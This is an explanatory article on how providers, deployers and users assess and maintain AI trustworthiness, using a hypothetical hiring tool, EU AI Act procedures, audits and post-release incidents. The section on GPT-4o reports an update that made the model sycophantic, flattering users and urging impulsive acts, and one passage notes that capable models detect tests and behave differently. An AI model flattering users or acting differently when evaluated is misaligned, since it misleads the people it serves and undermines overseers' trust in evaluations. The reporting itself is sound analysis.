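# How the trustworthiness of AI systems is assessed and maintained by providers, deployers and users

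## Who provides, deploys and uses an AI system, and what each relies on

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Hospitals, banks, employers and public offices use such systems, often ones they did not build. Typically one company trains a model, another builds a product on it, a third organisation puts the product into use, and somebody acts on the output or is affected by the result. Assessing the system's trustworthiness means finding out whether it does what these people can reasonably expect of it, and maintaining it means making sure the system still does so after release, as the model, the product and the circumstances of use change.

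In a hypothetical but typical hiring case, a model company trains a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue and answer text, and runs it on a cloud host's computers. A software firm rents access to the model and builds a tool around it. The tool compares each job application with the vacancy and returns a score from 0 to 100 with a short explanation. An employer buys the tool, and one of its recruiters opens the ranked list each morning and decides whom to invite. An applicant sends in a CV, is rejected, and may know only the employer's name.

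Everyone here relies on somebody whose work they cannot fully check. The recruiter assumes that a score of 80 means a better match than a score of 60. The employer relies on the software firm for that assurance, and the firm did some testing before the sale. The software firm relies on the model to keep behaving as it did in those tests, and on the host to keep it running. The model company also depends on its customers to use the model for tasks it suits. The applicant relies on all of these parties without having a contract with any of them.

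### Trustworthiness and trust

Evaluators commonly start from the definition in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, which defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to the definition's notes, the relevant characteristics vary with the sector and the product, verifying means measuring or showing by objective evidence, and the term applies to organisations and data as well as to products. An employer can therefore ask about the trustworthiness of a software firm as well as that of its tool. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) still builds on this wording.

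The definition does not specify which expectations count. An expectation should matter only if it is justified, given what the supplier promised, what the law requires and what the evidence can support. An employer might expect the tool to predict who will stay for ten years, but no CV can support that prediction, so failing to make it would be a poor reason to call the tool untrustworthy.

For a list of what people may expect, the usual American reference is the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its chapter on the subject, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), has seven characteristics:

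- validity and reliability: the system does the job it is meant for, and does it consistently
- safety: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and copes with unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for them
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it arrived at an output and what the output means
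- privacy: it respects people's control over what others know about them
- fairness: the organisations behind it look for harmful bias and keep it in check

Validity is a necessary condition for the other characteristics. If the hiring score does not track suitability for the job, protecting privacy does not make the system trustworthy. Validity is also specific to an intended use, so evidence that a model answers general questions well does not show that it can rank nurses. Accountability and transparency matter for all the other characteristics, because outsiders can hardly tell whether an opaque system is fair or secure.

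The characteristics can conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. Analysis can measure these trade-offs, but NIST acknowledges that it doesn't determine what to give up. Developers and deployers may also see the same characteristic differently. The software firm may look at average accuracy across all its customers, while the employer may look at accuracy for warehouse jobs in one town. The list of characteristics may also change, because NIST is revising the framework. According to the notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

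Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and it can exist without trustworthiness, or the reverse. The recruiter might trust an untrustworthy tool, following its ranking because the first few shortlists looked sensible, when nobody has checked whether it marks down people who took time off to raise children. The recruiter might also ignore every score from a trustworthy tool because of a bad experience with an earlier product, even though the software firm has tested the tool on the employer's own past vacancies, published the error rates and kept checking them. Surveys of how much people trust AI measure only the attitude, so they cannot replace evidence about the system.

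### Provider, developer, deployer

European and American texts classify the parties in similar but not identical ways. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change these definitions.

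In the hiring case, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose model. The software firm is the provider of the hiring system and also a "downstream provider", because it integrates a model into that system. The model company and the host are the software firm's upstream suppliers. The employer is the deployer. The recruiter is a user, meaning the person who operates the tool, and is not a deployer because they work under the employer's authority. The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom the system helps to decide. Article 3 does not define "user" or "affected person".

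American documents usually use the terms "developer" and "deployer", as in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the Colorado law replaces the state's broader AI Act of 2024 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and it expressly protects job applicants. Scoring and ranking count as material influence. A tool that only summarises applications for a human reader, with no score or inference that sways the outcome, is not covered. If the software firm removed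 the score from its product, the companies in the chain might no longer count as developers and deployers under the law.

"Developer" looks like a synonym for "provider", but the two words catch different companies:

- **A reseller.** A company that sells another firm's hiring tool is a developer in Colorado, where selling or licensing is enough. In the EU it is normally a distributor, and becomes the provider if it has the tool made and markets it under its own name.
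- **An employer that builds its own tool.** In the EU it is provider and deployer at once, since putting a system into service for one's own use counts. In Colorado a company that develops a tool for internal purposes, and does not make it available to others for such decisions, is only a deployer.
- **The model company.** In the EU it is a provider of a general-purpose model whatever its customers build. In Colorado the maker of a component is a developer only if it intended, marketed or contracted the component for such decisions, and not if somebody integrated it without the maker's actual knowledge.

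Each role carries its own legal duties, so these differences matter, above all for the model company. A role describes an organisation's relation to one particular system, and the same organisation can hold several. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. An organisation's role can also change with what it does. If the employer fine-tunes the model by training it further on its own past hiring decisions, it becomes, in NTIA's terms, a downstream developer as well as a deployer.

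### The layers of the deployed tool

What the recruiter sees as one product consists of four layers, and different organisations control them.

| Layer | What it contains | Who can alter it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns input into output | Model company | Model company; everyone, if it publishes them |
| Serving software and hardware | The programs and chips that run the model, the numerical precision, filters on requests and answers | Model company and cloud host | Each mainly its own part |
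| Product layer | The software firm's instructions to the model, its settings, memory, document search and connected tools | Software firm | Software firm; the employer sees what the screen and manual show |
| Employer's data and settings | Vacancy texts, applications, extra criteria, the score below which nobody gets an interview | Employer, and the recruiter within limits | Employer; software firm, as far as the contract allows |

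The applicant can change only the application and usually cannot see anything else. The model company can technically see material from layers it does not control, because the software firm's instructions and the applicant's CV pass through its machines with every request. Whether it may keep or read that material depends on the contract.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that typically no single party can observe all the components of an AI system and how they interact. They worry that the components can cause harm in combination. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a rented classifier labels the combined text as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to fit the label.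 Each component does roughly what its maker intended, but the employee ends up as the subject of a formal report over a moment of ordinary stress.

The case is hypothetical, and Neumann and Singh do not measure how often such cases occur, but the hiring tool has the same structure. The software firm might instruct the model to disregard gaps in employment, and the employer might add a criterion that favours continuous experience. The model receives both instructions together, and each party may be unaware of the other's. Testing the model alone would miss the conflict, while testing the finished tool might reveal strange scores but not their source. Raza and colleagues therefore treat the deployable system, with its prompts, tools, interfaces and guardrails, as the main thing to assess.

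### What an API shows and hides

The software firm uses the model through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format in which one program sends requests to another. For each job application, the firm's server sends its instructions, the vacancy, the CV and a few settings to an endpoint, the network address at which the hosted model receives requests. The server gets the generated text back some seconds later, but the model itself stays on the machines that serve it.

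The customer can see what it sends and what it gets back, and can repeat this as often as it is willing to pay for. For example, it can send the same CV a hundred times, or change only the name and compare the scores. It cannot inspect the model's weights, the training data, the numerical precision at which the host runs the model, or any filter that alters requests or answers.

How much a customer can test a language model depends on what its reply includes. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights the maker has published) on their own computer can read all of these probabilities. Raza and colleagues note that practice varies for hosted models, with some providers returning only the few most probable tokens at each position.

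An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns can compare how likely it rates several possible answers and get the same result each time, without generating any text. The evaluator can also check calibration, which means checking whether the model is right about 90 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent confident. Without the probabilities, the evaluator has only the text, which depends on the settings and may differ between runs. The same model can score differently under the two methods. Open weights solve only part of this problem because, as Neumann and Singh observe, a company can wrap an open model in its own software and offer the result through an API, and that software remains as opaque as before.

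### How large the chains are

Nobody has a complete register of who supplies whom. The broadest public attempt so far may be the map that Cen and colleagues released in November 2026. They started with 36 large model providers and searched Google, month by month from November 2022, for reports of partnerships, investments, licences and other deals. They then used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company posts. The map links about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after stricter filtering that, among other things, removes names appearing fewer than three times.

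Many of these are investors, universities or government bodies rather than part of a product's supply chain. When Cen and colleagues count only companies joined by an established supply of goods, services or access, 1,705 remain. Some of the chains resemble the hiring case. ByteDance, for instance, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80 per cent of established ties between companies, measured by the number of reported relationships, not their monetary value.

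The individual entries seem sound. Cen and colleagues checked 50 at random against their sources and confirmed 45 in full. They could no longer check the sources for four, and one entry had the wrong status. This check cannot detect what the search missed. The search used English keywords from a San Francisco location and could not read pages behind paywalls. The resulting map is densest around the big model companies where the search began, and about 80 per cent of its links rest on a single document. A small software firm that sells a hiring tool to a regional employer seldom issues a press release, so the map covers deployers, users and affected persons least. The number of organisations behind deployed AI systems is probably far higher than the 9,700 counted.

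Even the companies in such a chain see only part of it, up to a limit researchers call the accountability horizon. The six parties to the hiring tool therefore face three practical questions. Can someone assess the tool once, before the employer starts using it, or must the assessment continue for as long as the tool is in use? Who is responsible for which part of it, when no one controls every layer? And if the work is continuous, what does it consist of?

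## Assessment before release: conformity assessments, certificates and audits

The EU AI Act sets out a detailed procedure, the conformity assessment, for judging an AI system once, before anyone relies on it. A provider must complete it before marketing a high-risk system. Recruitment tools count as high-risk, so in the hiring case the duty falls on the software firm. Because the rules apply to such tools only from December 2027, there is no record yet of how well the procedure works.

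### The EU procedure, step by step

The software firm would start from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, documentation, automatic logging, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The firm also needs a quality management system, which is a written set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Most of these requirements describe a goal or a process, and none sets a numerical limit on how many suitable nurses a hiring tool may wrongly rank near the bottom.

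The firm then collects its evidence in a technical file. Under *Article 11* of the Act it must do this before release and keep the file up to date afterwards. *Annex IV* lists the contents, which for the hiring tool would include:

- the tool's purpose, its version, and what the recruiter sees on the screen
- how the firm uses the rented model, and what it has changed or built around it
- the main design choices, including what the tool optimises for and any trade-offs
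- the test data, the measures of accuracy and the results, with every test report dated and signed by the person responsible
- the accuracy for particular groups of applicants, and the unintended outcomes the firm can foresee
- the means by which a recruiter can interpret and oversee the scores
- any later changes that the firm has already planned and tested
- the plan for monitoring the tool in use

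Smaller companies may give this information in a simplified way. The July 2026 amendment (official text on EUR-Lex) requires the Commission to draw up a form for them and outside assessors to accept it.

Who checks the file depends on the kind of system. *Article 43* contains the routes, and *Article 44* limits how long a certificate lasts.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Longest validity of a certificate |
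|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The provider | No certificate, so no expiry date |
| Biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards or specifications; otherwise an outside body | Four years, if an outside body issues one |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, often an outside body | Five years |

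The software firm would therefore assess its own hiring tool, following the Act's *Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's terms and examines its technical file against the requirements. It also confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match what the file describes. No outsider takes part, and the firm can sell the tool without anyone's approval, though an authority can ask for the file later.

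A biometrics provider that cannot assess its own system must use a notified body, an assessment organisation approved by a national authority. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor takes that role. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, can access the training and test data, and may demand further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It may inspect the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means have failed to establish whether the system conforms. After approval, it carries out periodic audits and may test the system again.

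For AI in a regulated product, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the law covering that product, with the AI Act's requirements added. The July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added an assessment of the quality management system and periodic audits to this procedure. It also confirmed that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. A manufacturer can still do without one if the product's law allows it, provided the manufacturer has applied official standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

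When the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. Under *Article 47*, the declaration must identify the system, and the provider must keep it available to the authorities for ten years. By drawing it up, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance. The provider then adds the CE marking, which is also used on toys and electrical goods in Europe. Because a hosted tool has no physical surface to mark, *Article 48* allows a digital marking that people can easily reach through the tool's interface or a machine-readable code.

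A notified body's certificate expires, and the provider can renew it only after a reassessment. The notified body must also suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct it in time. The hiring tool, which gets a lighter check, has no certificate to withdraw, and its assessment has no time limit. The software firm needs a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or the tool's purpose.

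### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A firm that assesses itself against broad goals needs a way to know when it has done enough. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, should provide one. The Commission said in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman that it reviews each standard once it is written and, if the result is positive, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

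Once the reference to a standard is published, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the legal obligation remains but the burden of evidence shifts. The provider can cite a shared method that reviewers have already found adequate instead of defending its own line by line.

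By late 2026 providers had only one such standard, EN 18286, on quality management systems. The two standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) with the sentence "This standard changes everything." According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, they adopted it on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

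The missing standards matter more for the hiring tool than the finished one. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The risk management draft was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards institute. To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 that a draft could skip its final vote after a positive round of comments. When this happens, they leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first edition may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

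EN 18286 supports a presumption that the software firm has proper procedures, but not that its scores are accurate or fair, and the coming standards may not settle that either. The draft risk management standard requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but, as DIN's *AI Risk Management* notes, does not specify acceptable levels, so two firms could both follow it and accept quite different error rates.

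Bisconti and Galisai think that a general standard cannot set the thresholds itself, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the methods and additional standards for each sector to set the thresholds. A more basic difficulty, in their view, is that standard tests depend on two laboratories being able to repeat a measurement and agree, whereas an AI model may answer the same input differently from one run to the next. They propose requiring stable measurements rather than identical outputs. For example, a laboratory might put the same 500 CVs through the hiring tool several times and check that the error rate stays within a stated range.

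Until standards or substitute specifications cover the technical requirements, a biometrics provider cannot choose self-assessment. The firm may assess its hiring tool itself with or without standards, but without them it has to describe in its file how it met each requirement by other means.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Providers of these models may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, according to the text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

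### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. A management system consists of the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. An outside certification body audits the management system, normally in two stages.

In the first stage, the auditor reads the software firm's documents, which would include its AI policy, its method for assessing risks and effects on people, and a statement of which of the standard's controls it applies and why it leaves any out. Some weeks later, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. For example, the auditor might check whether anyone assessed the hiring tool's effect on applicants before launch, and who dealt with a fault found by an internal review. If no serious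 failing remains, the firm receives a certificate for three years. The auditor returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and a full recertification must take place before the certificate expires.

All this is evidence about the organisation. An auditor can establish that the firm tests its tool for bias and that a manager reads the results, but the standard sets no maximum error rate, and the auditor does not usually run CVs through the tool. Two firms can therefore hold the same certificate even if one firm's tool ranks applicants well and the other's does little better than chance. A certificate may also cover only part of an organisation's business, so a buyer should check the scope printed on it. In the EU, the certificate does not create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not published a reference to ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard.

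The case for certifying management rests on the premise that good procedures produce good systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls this premise widely accepted and relies on it, but acknowledges that testing it rigorously would require long-term studies across several fields. The premise is plausible, because a firm that never checks for bias is unlikely to find it. It is unknown how much an employer can infer about a particular tool from the certificate, or from conformity with EN 18286.

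### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City, by contrast, requires a numerical measure of bias. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

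The central figure is the impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and works out what share of each group scored above it. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest share of any group.

Suppose the hiring tool scored 600 men and 400 women, and 330 of the men (55 per cent) and 170 of the women (42.5 per cent) scored above the median. The impact ratio for women is 42.5 divided by 55, or about 0.77. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

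Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.77 complies with it by publishing the figure, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

The ratio is easy to calculate and compare, but it covers little of what makes a hiring tool trustworthy. A tool that scored applicants at random would be useless, yet its ratios would be close to 1. The audit also leaves out age and disability. An auditor may pool data from several employers who use the same tool, so an employer whose applicants differ from the rest could publish a good ratio that does not hold for its own vacancies.

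Early evidence suggested that few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look up 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5 per cent, and notices from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough to count, a judgement on which the law gives employers considerable discretion. An outsider cannot tell whether these employers complied with the law or violated it, a condition Wright and colleagues named "null compliance". This discretion may also explain the favourable ratios, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude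 that the law does not cover its tool.

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined the city department in charge of enforcement. The auditors checked 32 companies that the department had already reviewed and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. They also placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's public helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls did not reach the right department.

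The sample was small and the 17 cases were only potential violations, so the audit can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole city. Both teams looked at the same companies, so the difference between one and 17 must come mainly from how they reviewed them. Together, the two studies show that an audit duty can exist for years with little visible effect if employers decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks their decision. Neither study tested whether the published ratios were correct or whether the audits made hiring fairer.

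### Outside audits of frontier developers

Lawmakers have since turned to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

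A voluntary arrangement may produce audits sooner. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments agreed with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which auditors could use to judge those controls, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

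The employer would learn little about the hiring tool from either scheme. An audit of the model company may show whether the company responsibly manages the dangers of its most capable models, but the audit does not cover the products that other firms build on them.

### Proposals to certify deployed systems

Some researchers want independent assessors to certify the system in use. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) start from the economic problem that a company that spends heavily on safety and fairness has no convincing way to prove it, so buyers discount its claims along with everyone else's. Publishing the system's weaknesses can even hurt the company, because competitors and plaintiffs will read about them too, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids that risk.

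Investors seem to have the same difficulty. In a small 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a certificate based on outcomes, meaning a system's effects on people and institutions once it is in use. They distinguish these from outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates. They would also require evidence of benefit, as well as evidence that the system avoids harm. An assessor of the hiring tool might ask whether employers who use it fill vacancies with people who do the job well. This is much closer to what the employer wants to know, but nobody can answer it before release, so such a certificate could at best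 confirm a provisional verdict after release.

Kim and colleagues have built a more immediately usable method, which they call assurance rather than auditing. By this they mean examining both the results and the process behind them, at several points in a system's life, in order to improve it. Their assessor works out who is responsible for what at each stage, interviews those people using prepared questions, rates the system against a table of good practices, and writes a report with recommendations.

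The team tried the method on two real systems, a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The method worked in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. This is early evidence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The method's designers applied it themselves, and the experts judged how useful it seemed without using it on their own systems.

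### Arguments for and against a verdict at one moment

A verdict before release settles, on a known date, whether an AI system is adequate. The software firm knows when it may sell the system, and the employer knows which declaration to ask for. If disputes about adequacy stayed open indefinitely, a careful firm would struggle to decide how much testing was enough.

Shared standards also make AI systems easier to compare, at least in principle. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without them, every provider devises its own kind of evidence, which assessors must then learn to interpret. An employer choosing between two hiring tools could compare them more easily if both providers had run the same tests and reported the results in the same format. Only one European standard is in place so far, and it concerns management, so this benefit is still mostly in the future.

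The formal procedure also records who is responsible. Six parties contribute to the hiring tool, and after a failure each can blame another. Under the EU procedure, a responsible person has signed every test report and the software firm has declared that the whole system complies, so the firm cannot easily argue afterwards that the model was someone else's responsibility.

Cost is probably the strongest practical argument against repeating the full evaluation. Bisconti and Galisai, who do not think a single evaluation is enough, warn that repeating it in full can be prohibitively expensive. A small firm that had to do so after each edit to its AI system's instructions might well stop making improvements.

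Critics object that the company that profits from selling a hiring system also judges whether it complies. The reply is that authorities can demand the file, and that Article 43 lets the Commission require assessment by notified bodies for recruitment and the other self-assessed uses, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available. New York's experience gives some reason to doubt that the power to demand files is an adequate safeguard, because a power to check achieves little when the authority seldom finds problems. However, a European provider has less room to decide that the law does not apply, since the Act names recruitment as high-risk.

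Outside assessors also have a conflict of interest. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, and ISO auditors and New York bias auditors likewise depend on their clients. Accountants have long worked under the same arrangement, but Kim and colleagues note that mature professions have established standards and trained, independent practitioners, which AI assurance still lacks. There are some safeguards, however. A provider that applies to a notified body must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another, so it cannot try several at once and keep the most lenient. New York bars auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker, beyond the fee. Outside auditors also need enough access to find problems, and internal auditors, though less independent, often have access to data that outsiders never see.

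Papakonstantinou and colleagues instead object that most evaluations test the model and leave out the people, procedures and safeguards around it. They add that capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use. The first objection applies to benchmarks and audits of model companies. It applies less to the EU procedure, because its technical file has to cover the whole system, including human oversight and accuracy for particular groups. However, even a complete file describes the hiring tool as the software firm sells it, before the employer has added its own criteria.

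The hardest objection to answer is that even a flawless evaluation captures only one moment in the life of a system whose inputs and uses keep changing, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue. Bisconti and Galisai agree, but would keep the verdict as a starting point for later checks. The checks that take the least effort would run most often: automatic measurements continuously, structured tests at intervals, and a formal reassessment only when a change affects the system's purpose, its risks or the limits within which it performs reliably. The provider would have to specify in writing beforehand which changes require reassessment.

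## What changes after release, and which changes call for a new assessment

Model companies, cloud hosts and software firms keep changing AI systems after release, and the people and data around them change too. After a few months, the hiring tool the recruiter uses may differ in several ways from the one described in the software firm's technical file. These differences fall into six kinds.

| What changes | Who causes it | Example in the hiring case |
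|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model company | It trains the model further and keeps the old name |
| Serving infrastructure | Model company or cloud host | The host sends some requests to differently configured servers |
| Product layer | Software firm, or a maker of tools it builds on | The firm rewrites its instructions to the model |
| Data and context | Often nobody in particular | Applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots |
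| Use | Employer or recruiter | The employer ranks nurses with a tool tested on warehouse jobs |
| Availability of the model | Model company | It retires the model, so the firm has to move to another |

The software firm knows about the instructions it rewrites. It may never hear about the host's new server settings.

### New weights under the same name

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT began using the GPT-4o model in May 2024. Over the following year, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

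OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

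Before release, the update scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product sends to the model with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

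### Faults in the serving infrastructure

Answers can get worse even if nobody touches the weights. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described faults in the systems that run its Claude models. Anthropic serves these models on three kinds of chip and sells access both directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Three faults overlapped in August and early September:

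- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour two days later.
- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. The model then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai characters might appear in the middle of an English answer.
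- **Faulty token selection.** In late August Anthropic rewrote the code that picks each next token, in order to correct a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The rewrite removed an older workaround, which had been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens then sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

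About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's, so two firms using the same model in the same week could have had quite different experiences.

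Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that marks only the final answer may not detect a problem. Results also varied too much between runs for a small decline to stand out. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints in early August looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, its engineers didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change made that day. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and committed to running them continuously on the live service.

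These figures come from the company that made the mistakes, and outsiders cannot check them. But its account of what went wrong is detailed and unflattering enough to be credible.

A small average effect can still matter a great deal to one person. Suppose the hiring tool had used Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic and scored 200 applications in that worst hour. On average, 32 of them would have gone to the wrong servers. The ranked list would have looked ordinary to the recruiter, and the tool's accuracy over the whole month would hardly have changed.

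### Changes to the product layer

Anthropic's April 2026 report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, lists three changes that made Claude Code worse, this time in the software around the models. The changes also affected Cowork, another Anthropic product, and the Agent SDK, which other companies use to build their own agents. Companies that sent requests directly to the API saw no difference.

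On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change in a message inside the product, but most kept the new default, and many complained. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

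On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic called such idle sessions a corner case, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read the company's account, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

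On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between the model's actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

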